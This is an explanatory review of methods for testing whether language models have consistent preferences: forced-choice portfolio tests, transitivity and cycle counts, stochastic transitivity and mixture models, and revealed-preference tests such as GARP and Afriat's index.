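In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven have published weights, so they could read the logits directly. The other five are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's, they had to ask each question 20 to 50 times and count the answers. Two of the closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were versions from mid-2024.

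Each prompt offers a choice between two investment portfolios, described by their expected returns and standard deviations. It limits the answer to "A or B only" and ends with "I choose Option". The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary and represents risk. Expected returns range from 2 to 18 per cent in steps of one percentage point, and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent in steps of five, which makes 17 × 10 = 170 portfolios. The answers are used to calculate six indices, each ranging from 0 to 1.

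| Index | What it measures | Range over the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of probability that goes to the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the model splits its probability when both labels describe the same portfolio | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Share of pairs in which a portfolio with a higher return and less risk comes out ahead | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Share of chains a ≻ b ≻ c in which a also beats c | 0.857–1.000 |
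| Continuity | Share of paths from a worse portfolio to a better one that pass through indifference with a third | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How stable the odds between two portfolios are when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122–0.920 |

Four models produced no cycles. The paper's text gives the lowest transitivity score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Some of Haiku's cycles may be due to chance, since the researchers estimated its preferences from about 25 answers per question. Even so, 0.857 is well above the score of about 0.5 that a model would get by tossing a coin for every answer.

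Reflexivity was below 0.1 in nine of the twelve. Mistral's Ministral 3 scored 0.088, so the less favoured label got about 4 per cent of the probability on average, although both labels stood for the same portfolio.

These results can coexist partly because of how the indices work. Monotonicity and transitivity depend only on which option is ahead, whereas reflexivity and independence depend on the size of its lead. If a third portfolio reduces a lead from 2.0 to 1.0, the same portfolio still wins, but the independence score for that menu falls to 0.54. Buchanan and Foster also remove the position bias before they score transitivity. In a third of the pairs used to score transitivity, one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk, which makes the comparison easy. The high scores are good evidence that the models rank these portfolios consistently when the tester averages over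 both orders, but somebody who asks once, in one order, should expect less consistency.

For the seven models with published weights, the appendix reports how often a model picked the same label before and after the two portfolios were swapped, so that position alone decided the outcome. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs that the researchers had designed to be about equally attractive to the model. The 14 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Foster's claim in the main text that position matters only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence.

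They also fit a utility function, in which a portfolio gains from a higher return and loses β points for each unit of the average squared return. All twelve models had a positive β, so they were averse to risk. But rewording the question could change the estimate a lot. In Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B), β was 0.0091 with the original prompt and 0.00015 with a compact version that stated the same facts, a sixtyfold difference. In Google's Gemma 4, it stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Rewording also lowered the transitivity of Ministral 3 from 0.994 to 0.893. It therefore seems reasonable to assume stable utilities for some of these models but not for others, even when the only subject is portfolios.

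### Adding an option that should not matter

Within one prompt, the softmax guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the ratio P(A)/P(B) equals e^((u_A − u_B)/τ), which does not involve C. But adding C to the list changes the prompt, so the network calculates new logits for A and B.

Buchanan and Foster score each menu as 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds of choosing A over B when a third portfolio is added. If the change were the same for every menu, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would mean that adding the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15, while a score of 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) would mean a factor of 1.17.

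Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes low scores on both reflexivity and independence. Their table only weakly supports this. The correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 on reflexivity but 0.802 on independence. Another explanation for low independence scores is the scale κ. If a model's logit gaps are all small, they can shift only a little, and the index doesn't correct for this. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the smallest estimated κ of the twelve, at 0.039, and Gemma 4 has the largest, at 1.482. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to three different scales, its independence score fell from 0.948 at the smallest scale to 0.496 at the largest. The range of independence scores across the models, from 0.122 to 0.920, is therefore partly due to differences in the size of their logit gaps.

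Failing this condition can be reasonable. Suppose a driver takes the ring road half the time and the toll road half the time, and then a second, identical toll road opens. Independence requires the ring road and the original toll road to keep their equal odds, so each of the three roads would get a third of the trips. If the driver sees no difference between the toll roads, it would be more sensible to keep taking the ring road for half her trips and split the other half between the toll roads. This objection doesn't apply when the added option is a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others, because such a portfolio gives nobody a reason to change the odds.

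Models that sort text into categories give similar results. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added one category at a time to a commercial model's list, and every addition shifted the odds. On customers' questions to a bank, adding an ordinary category changed the top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, and adding a near-copy of an existing category changed it in 15 per cent. On contested questions, the rates were 14 to 16 per cent for ordinary categories and 31 per cent for near-copies.

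In the sorting model, a decoy that resembled the wrong answer took probability away from it, much as the second toll road takes traffic from the first. Marketing researchers might expect the shift to go the other way. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect, in which a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not clearly worse than the other, reverses the choice between them.

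A preference relation built from a model's pairwise answers is a poor guide to its choices from longer lists. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) combined a model's answers about pairs to predict the probability of the correct option in a longer list, and the predictions missed by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

### What a forced choice hides

Buchanan and Foster's completeness index measures whether the model replies with a label on the list, which is less demanding than completeness in decision theory. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored lowest because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. When estimating utilities from sampled answers, the researchers discard any reply that is not A or B, so a model that refused nine times out of ten would still get a utility function, based on the one in ten replies that remained.

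Forced choices also make it hard to recognise indifference. A model with no preference still has to pick an option, and position bias may determine which. Averaging over both orders helps, since it should bring the gap between the options close to zero. But a gap of zero could also mean that the model has no way of comparing them. Improving one option slightly is one way to distinguish these cases. If a driver is exactly indifferent between two roads, taking 50 cents off one road's toll should make her prefer that road. If she cannot compare them, because one is quicker and the other passes her mother's house, she may still have no preference after the discount.

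Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. The researchers then compared the resulting rankings of 16 values with the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once neutral answers were allowed in the abstract questions, presumably because the model had stronger preferences in the remaining comparisons. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because few clear choices remained.

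Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices often impose a preference where there may be none. A sceptic could reply that developers train chatbots to avoid taking sides, so "Depends" may be a habit that conceals a preference. Two other studies found that adding such an option changed little. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models were asked to choose between sources that contradicted each other. When "Can't be answered" was an option, all 13 models still had transitive preferences between types of source, and 11 kept the same ranking as without it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examines social bias and finds that a neutral option rarely shifts the remaining answers by more than five percentage points.

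How readily a model chooses a neutral option also varies for reasons unrelated to its preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with no valid solution, where "none of the above" was correct. Three models chose it 56 to 61 per cent of the time, and a Claude 4.5 model chose it 3 per cent of the time. None chose it when a solution existed. A model's never abstaining is therefore weak evidence of a definite preference. It seems safer to ask each question both with and without a neutral option, and to report the share of neutral answers alongside any ranking.

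### What a one-token answer leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a test that reads the first token prevents this. Buchanan and Foster accept this limit and say they measure a model's default preference before it reasons, which is relevant if someone deploys the model to answer directly.

Reasoning can change that default. When four of the smaller models explained themselves before answering, the position bonus grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 (8B) it also changed sign. In Llama 3.1 (8B) it went from 0.17 to 2.63. Llama's estimated risk aversion nearly halved, while the estimate rose in two other models. But reasoning sometimes makes answers more consistent, as *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

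Reasoning before answering also makes the logits harder to interpret. Once a model has written "so the ring road is the better choice", the next token is almost certain, and its logit mostly reflects the conclusion already reached. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning lead to A with 99 per cent probability and the other half lead to B with 99 per cent probability. Overall it chooses A half the time, but the logits after each chain show a strong preference rather than indifference. To measure such a model's preferences, the tester has to let it reason to the end many times and count the answers.

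## Testing transitivity with repeated pairwise choices

### Counting cycles

Suppose a language model chooses between a ring road, a toll road and a back road, two at a time. Its three answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, two of which are cycles. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would therefore produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, and a cycle rate means little unless it is compared with this figure.

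Some studies count differently. They look for chains, in which A beats B and B beats C, and record how often A then fails to beat C. For a coin-tosser, that happens half the time. Both counts are legitimate, but they give different numbers for the same behaviour. A transitive triple contains one chain, whereas a cycle contains three, because a chain can start from any of its options. If a share r of all triples is cyclic, the share of chains that fail is

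3r / (1 + 2r)

which is 0.5 when r = 0.25. When cycles are rare, the chain count is almost three times as high as the triple count. Buchanan and Foster scored chains in their portfolio test, and Claude 4.5 Haiku failed on 14.3 per cent of them, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of triples. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the share of triples that are consistent, a score on which coin tosses would earn 75 per cent.

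If the model has compared every pair among n options, nobody has to inspect the triples one by one. Let s_i be the number of comparisons that option i wins. Then

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term counts all the triples. In a transitive triple, exactly one option beats the other two, and s_i(s_i − 1)/2 counts the triples in which that option is i. Subtracting the transitive triples from the total leaves the cycles.

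*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) turns this count into the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised to measure the reliability of human judges. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The maximum number of cycles is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of options and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. Choices made by coin toss have an average coefficient of 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, so a coefficient of 0.5 is no better than chance for five options but far better than chance for fifty, where coin tosses average 0.06.

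### Cycles in language-model judges

Much of the evidence on cycles comes from language models that developers use to pick the better of two texts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) had three models compare long answers to questions, and reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. But the paper sets aside triples whose first two results do not form a chain, for instance because the same answer won both times. If the reported rates are shares of the remaining triples, and the answers were in no particular order, the three models produced cycles in about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all triples.

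Gupta and Kumar (2026) obtained similar figures in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* by counting all triples. Their four judges, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (70B), compared eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, the average share of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8 per cent for Llama to 4.1 per cent for Mistral Small.

Gupta and Kumar warn that these averages hide a problem, because between 33 and 67 per cent of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it was assessing. That share depends on how many chances there are for a cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples and 28 pairs, and only 40,320 of the 2²⁸ possible sets of answers contain no cycle, so random answers would produce at least one cycle for 99.98 per cent of documents. The uneven distribution of cycles across documents is better evidence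 of a problem. On its worst document, Mistral Small produced 17 cycles, compared with an average of 14 for random answers. Gupta and Kumar found that the documents with many cycles were typically those whose summaries differed only slightly in quality. They also found that removing the cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to those of human raters.

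*Back to Blackwell* (2026) also measured the share of prompts with at least one cycle, and found that cycles were frequent once the judge had enough responses to compare. The share fell, but not to zero, when the judge assessed each checklist item separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

When a leaderboard compares every system with a single reference system, cycles can make the ranking depend on the choice of reference. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With C as the reference, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A, although the judge prefers A when it compares them directly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found this sensitivity in AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard.

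### From single answers to choice rates

A cycle count describes only one run of questions, and the answers may differ in another run. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a program that draws a random ranking at the start of each run and uses it to answer every question. No run contains a cycle, yet the program has no stable preference. Conversely, a program could give the same cyclic answers in every run. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models prioritize homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model always had the highest coefficient of consistency within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

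Repeating every question lets researchers restate transitivity as a condition on how often the model picks one option over another. They mainly use three such conditions. Let P(A, B) be the probability that the model picks A over B.

Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.5 whenever P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 0.5. It holds exactly when a single ranking of the options gives the majority choice in every pair.

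Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) starts from the same premises but requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). We would expect this if each option had a fixed score and independent noise from a single distribution. If A scores above B and B above C, then A's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B or B's lead over C, so noise should overturn it less often.

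The mixture model allows the ranking itself to vary. Each time the model answers, it draws one of several transitive rankings at random and follows it. P(A, B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, which leads to the inequality

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

for every three options in every order. For up to five options, rates that satisfy this inequality fit some mixture of rankings. With more options there are further inequalities to check.

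Suppose the rates are P(A, B) = 0.7, P(B, C) = 0.6 and P(A, C) = 0.55. They satisfy WST because the majority choice in every pair agrees with the ranking ABC. They violate SST because P(A, C) is less than P(A, B). They satisfy the mixture model because a mixture of ABC 55 per cent of the time, CBA 25 per cent, CAB 15 per cent and BCA 5 per cent reproduces them. For example, A is above B in ABC and CAB, which add up to 70 per cent.

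Suppose three members of a family share a car and each drives it a third of the time. One ranks the roads ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Someone who watches only the car will see each of these preferences two thirds of the time, which violates WST even though each driver's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.

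Rates can also satisfy WST without satisfying the mixture model. *Do large language models rank moral values?* points out that this happens if A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C only half the time. Every ranking in the mixture would need A above B and B above C, so A would have to beat C every time. A tester who reports that a model "is transitive" therefore has to say which condition it satisfied.

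### Bayes factors and the Llama models

Observed rates differ from the true ones by chance, so a tester needs a way to decide whether a violation is real. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis is that the rates satisfy WST or the mixture model, and the other puts no restriction on them.

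One way to understand the calculation is to treat every combination of rates as equally likely at the outset. Five options have ten pairs and so ten rates. About 12 per cent of the possible combinations satisfy WST, and about 5 per cent satisfy the mixture model. The observed answers make some combinations more probable than others, and

Bayes factor = probability of the condition after the data / probability before

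If WST has a prior probability of 0.12 and a posterior probability of 0.60, its Bayes factor is 5. If the posterior probability is 0.03, the factor is 0.25. Song and colleagues counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

The researchers tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. Each question offered two gambles from a set of five, such as a 7/24 chance of 5.00 or an 8/24 chance of 4.75. The five sets came from earlier experiments on people. The researchers used six formats, writing the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes as plain numbers, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar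 sign. They presented each pair in both orders and used ten random seeds, collecting 60,000 answers in total, and calculated 600 Bayes factors.

Only 11 of the 600 were below 0.316. Ten were against the mixture model and one was against WST. All 11 came from models with the further training, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt combined percentages with dollar signs. Song and colleagues suggest that the further training may have caused the violations, but they did not test this.

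The results are weaker evidence in favour of these models than the small number of violations suggests. Some of the other 589 factors may have been inconclusive rather than supporting transitivity. A model without preferences can also produce support for the mixture model. If it tossed a coin for every answer, all its rates would be 0.5, which fits a mixture that contains every ranking equally often. The same would be true if it always picked the first-listed gamble, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before calculating the rates.

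They found that the mixture model, the stricter of the two conditions, had the highest Bayes factor in most cases. Its strictness helps because a Bayes factor cannot exceed one divided by the condition's initial probability, a limit of about 8 for WST and 20 for the mixture model. When the answers fit both conditions comfortably, the condition that allows fewer possibilities gets the higher Bayes factor.

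### One noisy ranking or several

Researchers who find cycles in a language model's answers often treat them as noise around one underlying ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used seven models with published weights, from OLMo 3 (7B) to Qwen 3.6 (35B), and four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to them.

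Fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. The labels were randomly chosen letters, so a preference for the letter A could not favour any particular item.

To measure violations of SST, Chawla and colleagues first sort the items by their average win rate against all the others. For each triple i, j, k in that order, they calculate

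max(0, max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik)

where p_ij is the observed rate at which i beats j. For the rates 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, the result is 0.15. The average over all triples is the SST deficit.

Some deficit will appear by chance even if SST holds, because the rates are estimates. To find out how much, the researchers fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the predicted rate. They then simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compare the simulated deficits with the real one. The real deficit is significantly larger for nearly every model and task.

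Differences between prompts could have produced this result, since a model might follow a different ranking under each set of instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the test separately for each combination of instructions and order. The violations remained in every case they report, including the factual tasks, but varied greatly in size. For OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas, the typical deficit was 0.092 (about nine percentage points) larger than in the simulations. For Qwen 3.6 on city populations, it was only 0.0002 larger. Both differences were statistically significant, so significance alone is a poor guide to how inconsistent a model is.

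An SST deficit also does not measure how often a model's majority choices form cycles, since the rates 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55 violate SST without forming one. Some of the violations do come from cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B) chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues write that every random utility model satisfies SST. This is true of the models they have in mind, in which each option has a fixed score and the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, but not of random utility models in general, where the utilities of different options can be correlated. *Do large language models rank moral values?* explains that the general model is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, which can violate SST. The test therefore counts against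 a single ranking with independent noise but not against a mixture. It also uses the gap between two options' average win rates to approximate the gap between their scores, which works well only when the scores are fairly close together.

The next step was to fit a mixture. In the fitted model, an answer starts with a random draw of one set of scores, which Chawla and colleagues call a component. Component k has probability π_k. The language model then either tosses a coin, with probability α_k, or follows the Bradley–Terry rule with that component's scores θ:

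P(A beats B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_Ak − θ_Bk)))]

The researchers allowed up to five components and summarised the result as an effective count, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k). Two equally likely components give a count of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.4.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
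| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Eight of the 28 counts are 1.00, so one set of scores was enough for some models on some tasks. One set was enough for Gemma 4 on everything except jokes. The largest counts are less certain because, in trials on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. A count of 4.89 is also close to the limit the researchers had set. Four of the fits also failed numerical convergence checks.

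A mixture with more components can always fit the same data at least as well as one with fewer, so Chawla and colleagues also tested prediction. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted both the mixture and a single set of scores to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as the single set of scores. It helped most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and cities. Four of the seven models had an effective count above 2 on cities, so extra components do not always improve predictions much.

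The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. For half-lives, Gemma 3 needed only one component, but its typical SST deficit was still 0.041 larger than chance would produce. Something other than a switch between rankings must be responsible, possibly noise that affects similar items together. Chawla and colleagues say their method cannot tell such noise apart from a mixture.

They interpret the car dilemmas as evidence that language models contain several systems of value, perhaps because many people with incompatible views wrote the training text. The human answers make this somewhat plausible. Their largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, was a preference for sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, was a preference for sparing doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's only component resembled the first of these, with a rank correlation of 0.68.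 But Gemma 3's two components matched neither, and the researchers found them hard to interpret.

Separate components in a fitted model do not necessarily represent different values, because they also appear in factual tasks. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 placed it third in two components, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in the component with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion, and refer to plural values only for jokes and moral dilemmas. The fitted model has the same form in both cases, however, so distinguishing confusion from plural values requires other evidence. They suggest examining the models' written reasoning or internal activity, but have not yet done so.

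### Ranking moral values

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests both WST and the mixture model on moral choices. It uses short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one question, the language model must decide whether it is worse for a boy to throw rocks at cows or for a student to copy a classmate's exam answers.

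Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote six blocks of questions on these pairs, ranging from more to less severe wrongs, and presented each block in both orders. They tested five models in early 2026 with reasoning switched off, which gave 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 sets of choices. They read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from each model's output, so there was no sampling error.

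| Condition | Sets that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the majority in every pair (WST) | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts at least 90 per cent of choices in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

No model satisfied any condition on all 12 of its sets. GPT-5.2 did best, satisfying WST on 10 sets and the 90 per cent condition on six. DeepSeek V3.2 satisfied WST on nine sets and the 90 per cent condition on none, so its choices usually implied a ranking but did not follow it consistently.

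The majority choices were largely transitive within each set, although the researchers conclude that most of the sets had weak or unstable orderings. A set fails WST if just one of its 35 triples is cyclic, and 15 of the 24 failing sets had only one. Across all 60 sets, the paper's appendix lists 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or 1.9 per cent, which is within the range that Gupta and Kumar found for judges. Coin tosses would make 25 per cent of triples cyclic, and only 0.24 per cent of all possible answer patterns for seven options are free of cycles.

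The low pass rate for the mixture model also needs careful interpretation, because an AI model can fail it while following one ranking almost perfectly. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.99, the mixture model requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.98, so an AI model that picked A over C 95 per cent of the time would fail. This explains how Llama 4 could have a set that met the 90 per cent condition when none of its sets satisfied the mixture model. Failing in this way is weak evidence about whether an AI model weighs moral principles.

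Reversing the order of the two descriptions caused more serious problems. It changed either the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of the 30 pairs of sets. The rankings were often transitive, but they depended on the order of the descriptions. In the fourth block, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. Four of the five models then satisfied both WST and the mixture model, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but in its appendix the individual rankings for both orders of the fourth block match the averaged one. The agreement between models may come partly from the materials, because human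 raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty in every block.

Averaging can hide violations of the mixture model but cannot create them. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, and an average of sets that fail may be one too. Averaging can both hide and create violations of WST. For example, suppose P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(A, C) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The majority choices in each set follow a single ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Removing position bias still requires averaging over the two orders, but it seems wise to report the results for each order as well, and not to average over different descriptions at the same time.

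### Violations that these tests can miss

When a tester saves money by asking about only some of the pairs, the share of triples that can be checked falls much faster than the share of pairs. If each pair has a probability p of being included, all three pairs in a triple are included with probability p³. With 50 items and half the pairs, only about 2,450 of the 19,600 triples can be checked. Pokharel and colleagues show that these triples still give an unbiased estimate of the overall cycle rate, though any of the untested triples could be cyclic.

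Missing pairs can also hide longer cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) gives an example of a four-item cycle that a score based on triples misses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If the model has also compared A with C, then A, B and C form a cycle if C wins, and A, C and D form one if A wins. But if the model has compared neither A with C nor B with D, no triple is complete, so there is nothing to count. *Aligning with Logic* therefore scores larger subsets too, and samples up to 1,000 of them when there are too many to check.

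A shared format can make a model look more consistent than it is. All of Song and colleagues' questions state a prize and a chance of winning it, so a model that always picked the larger number of dollars would pass every test of transitivity without considering the chances. The moral study uses one description of each principle throughout a block, so consistent answers may reflect something about those seven descriptions, such as how violent they are, rather than a ranking of principles. Even the four sets of instructions in Chawla and colleagues' study were similar. For jokes, they differed in whether they told the model to act as a comedian and in phrases such as "select" and "determine", so the controls would not remove an effect common to all four.

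Small samples make weak cycles hard to detect. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each at a rate of 60 per cent, and the tester asks each question 20 times. The majority of answers for a given pair has about a 76 per cent chance of matching the model's preference, so all three majorities form the cycle in only 43 per cent of tests. Even then, the tester could not rule out that the true rates are 50 per cent. The tester would need about 150 answers per pair to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 60 per cent from an even split at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing every pair among 50 items would therefore take more than 180,000 answers.

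## Testing choices under a budget

Pairwise tests need many answers because each answer compares only two options. Economists who study shoppers use a test that gets more information from each choice. The system receives a budget and a list of prices, and decides how much of each good to buy. If it spends $10 on one bundle, it has turned down every other bundle it could have bought for $10 or less. The tester then changes the prices, asks again, and checks whether the choices contradict one another.

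### What a purchase reveals

Let p be the list of prices and x the list of quantities bought, so that the total cost p · x is each price times its quantity, added up. Suppose the system buys bundle x_t at prices p_t. The purchase directly reveals that x_t is at least as good as another bundle x_s if x_s would have cost no more:

p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t

If the system bought x_t when x_s would have cost less, the purchase shows that it strictly prefers x_t. If x_s had been just as good, the system could have bought it and spent the change on a little more of something. The test therefore depends on a form of dominance, the assumption that more of a good is always better.

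Here is a system that buys apples and pears on two days:

| Day | Prices (apple, pear) | Bought (apples, pears) | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1, $2 | 2, 4 | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2, $1 | 4, 2 | $10 | $8 |

On Monday, the system could have bought Tuesday's bundle for $8 and an extra pear with the remaining $2. It bought 2 apples and 4 pears instead, which showed that it strictly prefers Monday's bundle to Tuesday's. Its purchase on Tuesday showed that it strictly prefers Tuesday's bundle to Monday's.

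The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires purchases to be consistent with one another. If they reveal that x_t is at least as good as x_s, either directly or by transitivity through a chain of other purchases, then no purchase may directly reveal that x_s is strictly better than x_t.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function that explains it and is continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good. A function explains the purchases if each purchased bundle has at least as much utility as any other bundle the system could have afforded at the time.

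The theorem comes with a way to look for the function. For each purchase, find a utility level U_t and a positive number λ_t, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases

U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t)

For the fruit, this requires U_Tue − U_Mon ≤ −2λ_Mon and U_Mon − U_Tue ≤ −2λ_Tue. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible because both λs are positive. So no well-behaved utility function explains the purchases.

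Suppose the system had bought 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday. Each bundle would still have cost $10 on the day it was bought, but $11 on the other day, so the purchases would not show which bundle the system prefers. Many functions would explain these purchases, such as the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears) and (2 × apples + pears).

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that because the result is an "if and only if", once a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with maximizing a utility function. The assumption that more is better is essential, because without it a function that gave every bundle the same utility would explain any purchases, much as Shah's utility function explained a car driving in circles.

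### How bad is a violation?

GARP either holds or fails, so economists have devised indices of how badly it fails. The most common is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a bundle as affordable only if it would have cost at most e times what the system spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences and the contradictions that depend on them. The CCEI is the highest e below which no contradictions remain. In the fruit example, the other bundle always costs 80 per cent of the budget, so the contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.8. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, which loosely means that the system wastes up to a fifth of its money.

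The money pump index measures what a trader could earn from the contradiction. Kader (2026) explains the reasoning in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*. On Monday, the system paid $10 for one bundle when the other cost $8, so exchanging the second for the first must have been worth at least $2 to it. On Tuesday, the reverse exchange was worth at least $2. A trader who provided both exchanges could have taken $4 of the $20 the system spent, an index of 0.2.

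More purchases can form many cycles, and researchers usually report the average index over all cycles that violate GARP. In an example from Kader with three purchases of three goods, three cycles have indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, which average about 0.19. But 25 purchases can form over a trillion cycles of length ten alone, and nobody knows a fast way to compute the exact average for large datasets, so Kader estimates it from random samples of cycles.

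Neither index measures how often a system contradicts itself. If the fruit buyer made another hundred purchases without any new contradiction, its CCEI would still be 0.8 and its average money pump index still 0.2. The Houtman–Maks index does reflect frequency, because it counts the purchases one has to discard to make the rest consistent.

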